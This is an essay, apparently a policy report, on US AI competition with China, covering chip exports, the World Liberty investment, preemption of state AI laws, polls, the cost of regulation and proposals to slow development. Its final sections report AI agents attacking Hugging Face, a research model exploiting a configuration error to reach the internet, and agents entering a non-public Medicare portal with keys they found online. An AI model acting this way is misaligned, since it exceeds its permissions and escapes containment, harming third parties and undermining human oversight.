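Reporters and members of Congress have raised questions about Nvidia's ties to the president and about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought many Nvidia chips. They have also questioned an Abu Dhabi investment in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family partly owns. Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* records the accusations that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, made on December 3. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* gives several of Huang's answers. ABC News' *White House faces questions over UAE royal’s investment in Trump family’s crypto* covers the investment.

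| | Established | Alleged | Denied | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and the president | Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang after he resigned | Warren suggested that donations, including $25 million pledged for Trump's ballroom, helped win the chip approvals | Huang said he did not believe Trump expected anything in return for his reinstatement | None reported; Congress is investigating |
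| Megaspeed | It was a major Nvidia customer | It sent restricted chips to China, and Commerce agents lost the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them | Huang said he did not believe it was diverting chips; Commerce said it followed proper procedure | Commerce put it on its trade blacklist in November 2026; no verdict reported |
| World Liberty Financial | The company confirms that it made the deal | The investment influenced the approval of chips for the United Arab Emirates | The company called this "100% false", and the White House denied any conflict of interest | None reported; a shareholder lawsuit is pending |

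The Commerce Department puts companies on its blacklist, formally the Entity List, when it sees a risk to national security or foreign policy. A listing is weaker evidence of chip smuggling than a court's finding. Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

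He resigned on November 12 after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this. He said he had not believed it and had given her no confidential information. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board, which reinstated him 11 days later. Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the directors, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

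### Which explanation fits Nvidia

The evidence for an exchange of favours is weak. Nvidia gave money and got a decision it wanted, but nothing public links a particular payment to the decision. The company also asked to sell Blackwell chips and never got permission, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, though that doesn't rule out a partial bargain. Warren also said that Trump apparently owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, which would give him a personal interest in the company's sales even without an agreement. Huang said he had not known about the shares.

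The policy partly reflects honest disagreement. Serious people worried about Huawei, and the January rule had real conditions. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

The way the department applied the rule is harder to explain as strategy. The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that Commerce had conducted any serious security review. Within three weeks of the first reports about Alice Huang, the department closed the overseas rental route, and it blacklisted Megaspeed a week later. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for some time, and the main change in November was the amount of attention this received.

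Capture therefore fits the record somewhat better than the alternatives, because an agency that had come to rely on a company's assurances would be likely to enforce the rules weakly and improve under scrutiny. But the Congressional Research Service reports complaints going back to at least 2016, before Huang became close to Trump, that BIS was slow to act against Chinese companies. Ordinary bureaucratic caution or a shortage of staff may therefore explain some of the weak enforcement.

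Company interest and national strategy clearly diverged here, though not always because of bad faith. Huang told the senators that he had focused on building the business and "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". A company can harm its country's position just by finding legal ways to sell more, as companies normally do.

### The Abu Dhabi investment

On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, an investment firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty. In May an Abu Dhabi fund that Tahnoon chairs said it would use World Liberty's digital token to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Shortly afterwards, the Trump administration agreed to supply the Emirates with advanced chips, which the Biden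 administration had declined to do for fear that China might get them.

International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) describes a proposal for up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42, an AI company that Tahnoon controls. Because Tahnoon was also behind the payment, an exchange of favours is more plausible here than in the Nvidia case.

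The timing does not prove an exchange. Trump also withdrew Biden's rule limiting chip sales to most of the world, so the policy change went well beyond one investor. His AI Action Plan promoted exports of American chips and models to friendly countries. The argument for this approach is that data centres in the Gulf will use either American or Chinese technology, and Washington should prefer that they use American technology. The main strategic objection is that the chips could still end up in China or serve Chinese users from abroad.

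Better evidence would come from comparing the Emirates' terms with those of similar countries that did not invest in World Liberty. Investigators would also need to establish what American negotiators knew about the investment. The case does not fit the usual meaning of capture well, because a foreign government, not an American industry, sought the decision.

A conflict of interest exists even if no one made a bargain. Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 showed that his companies received nearly $800 million from World Liberty and shared it with family members. The White House counsel said Trump has no involvement in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities. But when a president's family profits from a foreign official's investment, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a decision was strategic or commercial. The family would also keep the money even if the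 chips leaked to China and the United States was harmed.

### The campaign against state AI laws

The technology industry has also asked Washington to preempt state AI laws, but it has lost most of the votes so far. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later attempt to attach preemption to another bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. Trump then acted without Congress in December 2025, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold broadband funds from states whose laws his administration considered onerous.

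In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a federal AI law. David Sacks, its AI adviser, said that 50 different sets of state rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The plan would let states protect children and prosecute fraud, but not regulate how companies develop AI.

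The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had used the China argument against antitrust bills in 2021, lobbied for preemption too. Its economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he assumed would follow. The estimate does not measure how many months state laws would take off the American lead.

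Conflicting state laws are a nuisance. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do it. But his example concerns consumer websites and has very little bearing on who trains the best model. A strict national law would also resolve these conflicts, so wanting a single set of rules is separate from wanting light rules, though people have usually used the China argument to support both at once.

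In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI". After the Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

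### Why some laboratories came to accept state laws

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois safety bill, SB 315, which resembles laws in California and New York. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the approach "reverse federalism" and argued that if enough large states pass nearly the same law, they create a national standard in practice. Axios reported that the leading laboratories could accept such a standard and knew that a federal one would be much harder to get. A company that already complies with two similar laws also spends little more to comply with a third.

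OpenAI and Anthropic's support for a safety-reporting law is evidence against the strongest version of Sacks's claim. Both companies compete directly with Chinese developers and would lose customers if they fell behind, so they would be unlikely to endorse a law that they expected to make them lose their lead. However, this evidence applies only to laws of this kind and to companies large enough to handle the paperwork.

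An exchange of favours is a poor explanation for the preemption campaign. The industry spent heavily on the midterm elections, but the Senate had rejected preemption almost unanimously, and the administration had favoured deregulation on principle. Capture is more plausible in the White House, whose plan gave developers much of what they had asked for. But some support was probably sincere. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the same argument about competitiveness, which fits the institute's general opposition to regulation.

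The China argument helps AI companies in the preemption dispute but hurts Nvidia in the chip dispute, so one test of whether politicians believe it is whether they apply it in both. House Republican leaders endorsed the White House preemption plan in March, and in November Speaker Mike Johnson supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. This suggests that they believed the argument, although by November opposing Nvidia was also popular. The White House used the argument against state safety laws while it approved chip sales to Chinese companies. Its officials could defend both decisions by saying that America wins when its companies sell as much as possible, but that assumes the companies' interests are the same as the country's.

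## What experts and the public say

Politicians can rely on the China argument only while enough voters accept it or do not care. Surveys can test this. They can also suggest whether a politician would lose votes by ignoring a belief, but not whether the belief is true. In October 2026, 84 percent of American voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, though employment records still showed little job loss across the economy.

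### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI over the five years to September 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, read everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity keeps a famous professor's opinion from carrying extra weight, and answering again lets people who misunderstood a definition correct themselves. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 specialists completed all three.

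The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An expert who gave the levels 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points, in that order, would have an average severity of 3.5, close to the panel's figure for the worst risks. The experts did this once assuming companies and governments add no new safeguards, and once assuming they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

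| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive racing | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The five averages are too close to rank. The ranges around the probabilities also overlap, from 12 to 22 percent for racing and from 12 to 25 percent for concentration of power. Inequality and unemployment were outside the top five, but the panel gave them an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with safeguards in place. When the experts picked their three greatest worries, 23.5 percent chose concentration of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

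The panel estimated that safeguards would more than halve the danger from racing but cut the danger from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. Concentration started slightly higher than racing, so its smaller fall was not due to having less room to fall. The panel may think it is easier to slow a race than to undo a monopoly. One member wrote that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". The difference is small, though, and each expert may have imagined different safeguards.

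The panel gave most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, typically rating it 4 or 5 out of 5. It gave much less to users and the wider public, who are the most exposed to harm. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action by developers will not be enough because, as in the race models, a company that slows down bears all the disadvantage of doing so, while everyone shares the added safety.

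The study has a large gap on the dispute about competition. Saeri and colleagues defined competition as a source of unsafe releases and did not ask about its benefits, so an expert who thinks rivalry keeps the United States ahead could not record that view. They also did not ask what any safeguard would cost. Reducing the concentration of power can also intensify racing. Breaking up a developer would spread power but add a competitor, and the researchers did not ask the panel which danger it would rather accept.

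The Delphi panel's probabilities are probably too high. People could nominate themselves for the panel, which may have attracted worried people, and risk specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasts. Forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but they were estimating the chance of an event that kills at least 800 million people. The Delphi panel's threshold was $100 billion, about an eighth of American data-centre investment in 2026.

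### What economists have told pollsters

Economists know more than risk specialists about whether limits on large technology companies would weaken a country. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly polls prominent economists, has asked them whether rules set in advance, such as Europe's Digital Markets Act, would restrain dominant digital companies better than current methods. An economist could agree and still expect such rules to help Chinese rivals, so the answers are weak evidence about competitiveness. Answering a related question, Daron Acemoglu of MIT thought that the fast and uncontrolled rollout of generative AI called for a new regulatory response.

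Economists also have a domestic reason to worry about the cost of rules. The Clark Center's *Regulating Big Tech* describes investment by technology companies as increasingly important to American growth.

*An open letter to public officials*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, used the China argument against antitrust bills, as the industry's lobbyists had. But only people who agree with a letter sign it, so a hundred economists could sign one even if nine-tenths of the profession disagreed.

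The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public about AI's economic effects, including inequality, between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the economists expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 while economic growth stayed near its historical trend. They put the chance of exceptionally rapid progress at 14 percent. In that case, they expected much faster growth, a large rise in wealth inequality and a sharp fall in the share of people working or looking for work.

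The economists therefore expect rapid AI progress to bring both the largest gains and the largest rise in inequality. Supporters of competition want faster progress, so if the economists are right, achieving it would make the critics' complaint about inequality more pressing. The economists were judging the effects of rapid progress from any source, so the survey does not show that competition would cause the rise.

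### What Americans think of AI

Most Americans have become wary of AI, although the size of the majority depends on the question. Common Dreams cites the spring 2026 results from Pew and Gallup. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, Reuters, 2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* cover the autumn polls. NDTV Profit reports the NBC exit poll result.

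| Poll | When and whom | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Reported in March, Americans | AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited |
| Gallup | Spring, Americans | Building AI data centres locally | 71% opposed |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to September 20, 1,277 adults | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to October 5, 3,526 registered voters | Stricter government regulation of AI | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favour |
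| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October, Americans | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| NBC exit poll | November election, voters | Will AI harm society more than help it? | Two-thirds said harm |

In the September poll, 11 percent of people had a good opinion of AI, and half were unsure or gave no answer. In the ABC poll a few weeks later, almost everyone chose a side, and 42 percent had a good opinion. If the two samples were alike, about 62 percent of the undecided people lean towards "good" and 36 percent towards "bad". Opposition to AI is therefore broad, but the September figures make it look more lopsided than it is.

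In the ABC poll, 17 percent of people called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good. But respondents overall were evenly split on whether AI was good or bad for them personally.

Fifty-four percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. Similar majorities at every income level saw this risk, as did 66 percent of Democrats but only 36 percent of Republicans. Party therefore predicts this worry much better than income does, which is evidence against the claim that the public has simply noticed who is getting rich.

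The share who said AI was harming society rose from 36 to 39 percent between August and September, but this change is too small to trust because it is within the poll's 3-point margin of error. Opposition to letting AI choose the targets of military strikes rose from 49 to 57 percent in 14 months, which is probably a real change.

### Regulation, with and without a rival

It's easy to say yes to a question about regulation alone, because it doesn't mention any tradeoff. Reuters and Ipsos came closer to the political argument in September, when they asked which was more important for the United States. Seventy-three percent chose ensuring that AI is developed safely and responsibly, and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In the same poll, 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)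 also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

Mentioning foreign competition therefore did not turn the majority against caution. But the pollsters wrote "the rest of the world", and a named rival with a hostile government might worry people more. "Safely and responsibly" is hard to oppose, and the pollsters did not tell respondents how much safety measures might shrink the lead. The 23 percent might be higher in a political campaign full of warnings about Beijing.

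Pollsters could measure how much support for AI regulation depends on wording by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. One group would choose between safety and staying ahead of other countries, and another between safety and staying ahead of China. A third group could also be told that the rules would shorten the American lead by two months. Comparing separate polls cannot isolate the effect of wording, because they are taken on different dates from different groups of people.

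Reuters reports that when reporters ask Trump why he has not limited AI, he often says American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was behaving irresponsibly, called this an important concern but "not top of mind for most Americans". The September result fits his view, though he campaigns on one side of the question.

### How much AI decided votes

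Pollsters agreed in November that voters disliked AI, but they gave different impressions of how much this mattered in the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters described in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), found that most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country. About four in ten said they voted to express opposition to Trump.

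These results are compatible, because a voter can call many things a major factor but name only one top issue. Voters who opposed data centres mostly backed Democrats, but many would have done so anyway. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won among people who opposed a data centre in their community, according to CBS News (2026). He also led among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly. Most Republicans also opposed a nearby data centre but still voted for Republican candidates.

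The exit poll's two-thirds is also higher than the 57 percent in the October ABC poll, even though the voters were older than the population as a whole. People under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society, at 65 percent, but made up only about a tenth of the electorate. The question about future harm may have drawn more negative answers, or Democrats, who like AI less, may have turned out in greater numbers.

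So far public opinion has influenced local decisions more than federal ones. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, while Congress has passed no general AI law despite majorities for regulation in both parties. A city ballot needs only a simple majority, whereas a bill can need 60 votes in the Senate. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. If he is right, the industry will find it harder to get the preemption law it wants.

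### Is public opposition itself a cost?

Opposition to data centres could slow American AI directly, since compute is the country's best-documented advantage. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56 percent of voters backed limits on building data centres. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey repeatedly mentioned limits on energy and data-centre construction among the reasons capable AI might not produce quick economic gains, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

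Developers have used the China argument here as well. Kevin O'Leary, an investor who plans a 9-gigawatt data centre in Utah against strong local opposition, said on CNN that China will lead if Americans stop building data centres. He has an obvious interest in the project, and he assumes that a data centre refused in one place will not be built elsewhere.

A rough calculation suggests that moderate resistance would shorten the lead only slightly. The Institute for Progress's rule is that each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months of lead. By that rule, the lead would shrink by about two weeks if the leading developers lost a tenth of their compute, and by more than three months if they lost half. Restrictions in 43 cities probably delay most projects and move them elsewhere. National limits would matter much more, because companies could escape them only by building abroad.

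Treating opposition only as an obstacle also leaves out the reasons for it. Data centres are noisy and can raise electricity bills, so neighbours may object to bearing these burdens for someone else's project. Companies could address some of these concerns by paying for new power plants and quieter equipment. That would make data centres more expensive, but it might get them built sooner.

The rest of the opposition seems to come from distrust of AI. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help are more open to them. If distrust causes the opposition, safety rules that people believe in could speed up construction and so help the American lead. Exit polls cannot establish that distrust is the cause, because party loyalty could explain both attitudes. A better test would compare local votes on data centres over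 time in states that pass AI safety laws and in similar states that do not.

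## What rules, taxes or a slower pace would cost the American lead

Safety rules that people trust might speed up the construction of data centres, but most rules also take up some of a developer's time. Politicians who say that such rules would endanger America's lead seldom estimate the loss, which depends mainly on whether a measure slows development or stops it. Slowing progress by 2 percent loses 7.3 days a year. At that rate, it would take about 27 years to use up a lead of 6.5 months, which is near the low end of the measurements from 2026. A two-month halt would use up almost a third of the same lead.

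### Scott Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander, a blogger who sympathises with the AI safety movement, estimated the cost of actual safety laws in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. Under these, the largest developers would have to publish their safety policies and test whether their models could help someone hack critical infrastructure or build biological weapons. They would also have to warn the government of dangerous results and could not punish whistleblowers. His calculation has five steps:

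1. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allows $25 million for a company to do the work itself.
2. He expects OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests add a thousandth at most.
3. People who work at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1 percent of training costs.
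4. He adds another 1 percent for the rules that campaigners may want next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.
5. He assumes that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. If training costs 2 percent more, the advantage falls to about 9.8 times.

His figure for compute matters little here. Other estimates range from seven to sixteen times, but under the Institute for Progress's rule that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, a 2 percent rise in costs shortens the lead by about three days with any of them.

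The training cost matters more, and $25 billion may be too high. Korinek and Vipra put the cost of training a 2023 model at $130 million. If that tripled every year, it would reach about $3.5 billion in 2026. If the tests cost $25 million and the other burdens bring the total to $250 million, the rules add about 7 percent to the cost of training. The lead then shrinks by about ten days, which is still a small loss.

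Alexander's estimate is weakest where it converts delay into money. A rich company can pay 1 percent more for a model, but it cannot recover a month spent waiting for an official. The laws Alexander examined do not make anyone wait, though stricter ones might. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could eventually approve each large training run in advance, as they do for rocket launches. If approval took 30 days and a company had to stop and wait for it twice a year, the company would lose two months a year, far more than Alexander's estimate.

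Alexander thinks Colorado's AI Act of 2024 could do real damage. It requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in their decisions to carry out yearly assessments, notify the people affected and hear their appeals. The law would slow the spread of AI more than the training of models, and compute ratios do not measure that effect.

Alexander then compares safety rules with chip exports. The Institute for Progress projected that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage in compute to about twofold. By the institute's own rule, a fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead from about 11 months to about three, without counting any copying. Beijing's reluctance to buy has kept sales far below the projected level. Still, a politician who worries about losing three days to safety laws should worry much more about chip sales, and Alexander complains that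 David Sacks did the opposite.

Some safety rules may even lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their models' parameters from theft, and requiring chips to transmit their location would make them harder to smuggle.

### A French test of regulation

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen measured how French labour law affects innovation. The law puts extra duties on companies with 50 or more employees. They found that companies just below that size were less likely to innovate and responded less when demand for their products rose, because growing would subject them to the duties. They estimated that the duties work like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4 percent. The loss was mostly in minor improvements, with little effect on radical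 inventions.

A loss of 5.4 percent at the AI frontier would set it back about 20 days a year, which would use up a 6.5-month lead in ten years. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm to the leading laboratories, which already have thousands of employees and will not stay small to avoid a rule. It fits smaller developers better, because AI laws often apply only above a set amount of training compute, and a company just below that threshold might choose to stay there.

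| Measure | Loss of lead | Share of a 6.5-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that add 2% to training costs | about 3 days, once | 1% |
| Rules that slow progress by 2% | about 7 days a year | 4% a year |
| Rules as costly as the French labour duties | about 20 days a year | 10% a year |
| A two-month halt | 2 months, once | 31% |
| Half as much compute for the leading developers | 3.25 months, once | 50% |

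Gan's model gives a similar figure for the last row. If a laboratory halves the share of its compute that it spends on research, the takeoff period in the model lengthens from 18 months to 22.1. The delay is modest because chips keep arriving, so a slower laboratory has more of them at each stage than a faster one would.

### Whether China would keep its speed

The table assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their speed if American ones slowed down, but ChinaTalk argues that they would not. It compares them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. Chinese companies can train on American models' output, buy the same training data a few months later for a fraction of the price, and use efficiency methods that American laboratories have already proven. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

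According to the newsletter, the effect therefore depends on the kind of slowdown. Limits on compute, or on using AI to do AI research, would reduce the lead considerably but probably not eliminate it. If companies kept building but held each finished model back for six more months of testing, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from new models, and the real gap might not change much.

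This protection would take time to build up. A developer that is six months behind still has six months of published American work to learn from, so a two-month halt would shorten the American lead by nearly two months. Holding models back also leaves the best ones unreleased in company data centres, where spies could steal them. Belfield reported that in 2024 no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop a gang of cybercriminals.

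Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, assumes that a slower pace is good for safety and asks only what the United States would lose by it. He thinks the country can slow down because its real advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, which would take China years to match. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and regain it later.

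Parrack's other argument concerns the use of AI. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and China puts half of its unit into research. An American laboratory could match that research with half a unit, leaving the United States 8.5 units to run AI workers in the economy and the military, 17 times as much as China would have left. If three American laboratories each matched the Chinese research, the United States would have 15 times as much.

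Both arguments depend on effective export controls and assume that Chinese developers stay separate. Parrack himself raises the possibility that Beijing could pool those developers' chips, while American companies could not pool theirs.

### Amodei's limit

Dario Amodei made the American lead central to the debate about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it now helps to build its successors. He also pointed to July's attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act with little supervision) on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

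Amodei's plan has three parts. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

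Amodei argued that if democracies slow down alone by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, so that democracies can slow down more without falling behind.

His numbers do not quite match. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, but a lead of six to eight months would not allow even one. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 to 14 months if China had no American help, which would allow one extra year but not two. To get the time he wants, democracies would need China to slow down too, and he expects that part of his plan to be the hardest to verify.

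According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei. Neither the Chinese nor the American government supported him. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

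Trump's slogan has a good argument behind it. If AI speeds up its own development, each month of lead becomes more valuable as the technology advances. In Gan's model, development takes 15 of the 18 months to get halfway and three to cover the rest. A rival three months behind would be halfway when the leader finished, so losing those three months would be disastrous for the leader. On the same figures, though, a three-month lead is already enormous, and a country with a longer one could give up the extra months and still be far ahead.

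### Qian's reply

Zilan Qian doubts that any lead will ever seem large enough. When she visited Washington, people told her that tighter export controls would put the United States far enough ahead to feel comfortable slowing down. She asked how far that was, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from American policy that the answer is "the larger, the better".

She attributes this to anxiety more than to evidence. Many people still believe that China is about to win, whatever the measurements show. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how having a slightly better top model would lead to military domination.

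Qian is right that the argument has no end if nobody says how large a lead is enough, but a government could say. Suppose it wants developers to spend three months on safety work, and its estimate of the lead may be wrong by three months. It would then need a six-month lead, about what the United States has now. If officials published such a figure and still refused to slow down once the country reached it, that would be strong evidence for her view.

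### Does racing to deregulate make everyone less safe?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues against trading safety for speed, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He says it assumes that the lead will last, that rules slow innovation a great deal, and that the extra speed makes the country safer. He rejects all three assumptions, arguing that AI capabilities spread within months and that well-designed rules reduce uncertainty for companies. A country that abandons safeguards, he adds, also makes it easier for its enemies to use the technology for propaganda, cyberattacks and eventually biological weapons. If every country does the same, all of them become more vulnerable.

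Abiri's evidence on the lead is weak. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, but a smaller gap in percent need not mean a shorter lag in months. Each new capability spreads quickly, but the United States keeps producing new ones, so its lead can last even though no single advantage does. Much of the research on whether rules help innovation is about environmental regulation. One review he cites found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small, which is better evidence that rules do little harm than that they help.

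The best objection is to the last assumption. Abiri shows that all countries would be safer if none of them deregulated, but a government can set only its own rules. If China kept racing, as in Tan's race model, the United States would bear the drawbacks of caution without getting all of the benefits. The objection is weaker against rules that protect a country whatever its rivals do, such as requirements to secure models against theft or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

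Governments also have to choose when to act. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety research, write that acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier AI, but most such measures were voluntary.

### When companies did slow down

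The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that OpenAI halted training twice in three months in 2026. The halts were a small test of what a company loses by slowing down. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face. It lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

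In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. It had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, repaired the flaws they found and cut off internet access. By the company's count, reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They had not verified the company's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

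OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in September. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

There is no sign that Chinese rivals gained from these pauses, but a gain would be hard to see in public data. OpenAI's two halts add up to 25 days. The frontier has recently advanced 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so 25 days is worth about one point, and the uncertainty around a single model's score can span almost eight. On the LiveBench test, Chinese models' lag shrank between May and October, which includes both halts, by no more than it had in the months before, when nobody had paused. ChinaTalk's December estimate of a six-to-seven-month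 lag is also close to earlier estimates.

American rivals were better placed to gain because they were nearly level with OpenAI. Companies do not report weekly sales, so outsiders cannot tell whether customers moved.

These pauses were for repairs after accidents, so the lost time is as much a reason to avoid haste as to avoid caution. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Its agents had also entered a non-public Australian Medicare portal and collected US census data with access keys they found online, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of such incidents. A steadier pace may lose no time overall if it prevents setbacks like these. However, one company's setbacks over one summer are weak evidence for that, and a careful laboratory could still have accidents.

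### The White House Accord

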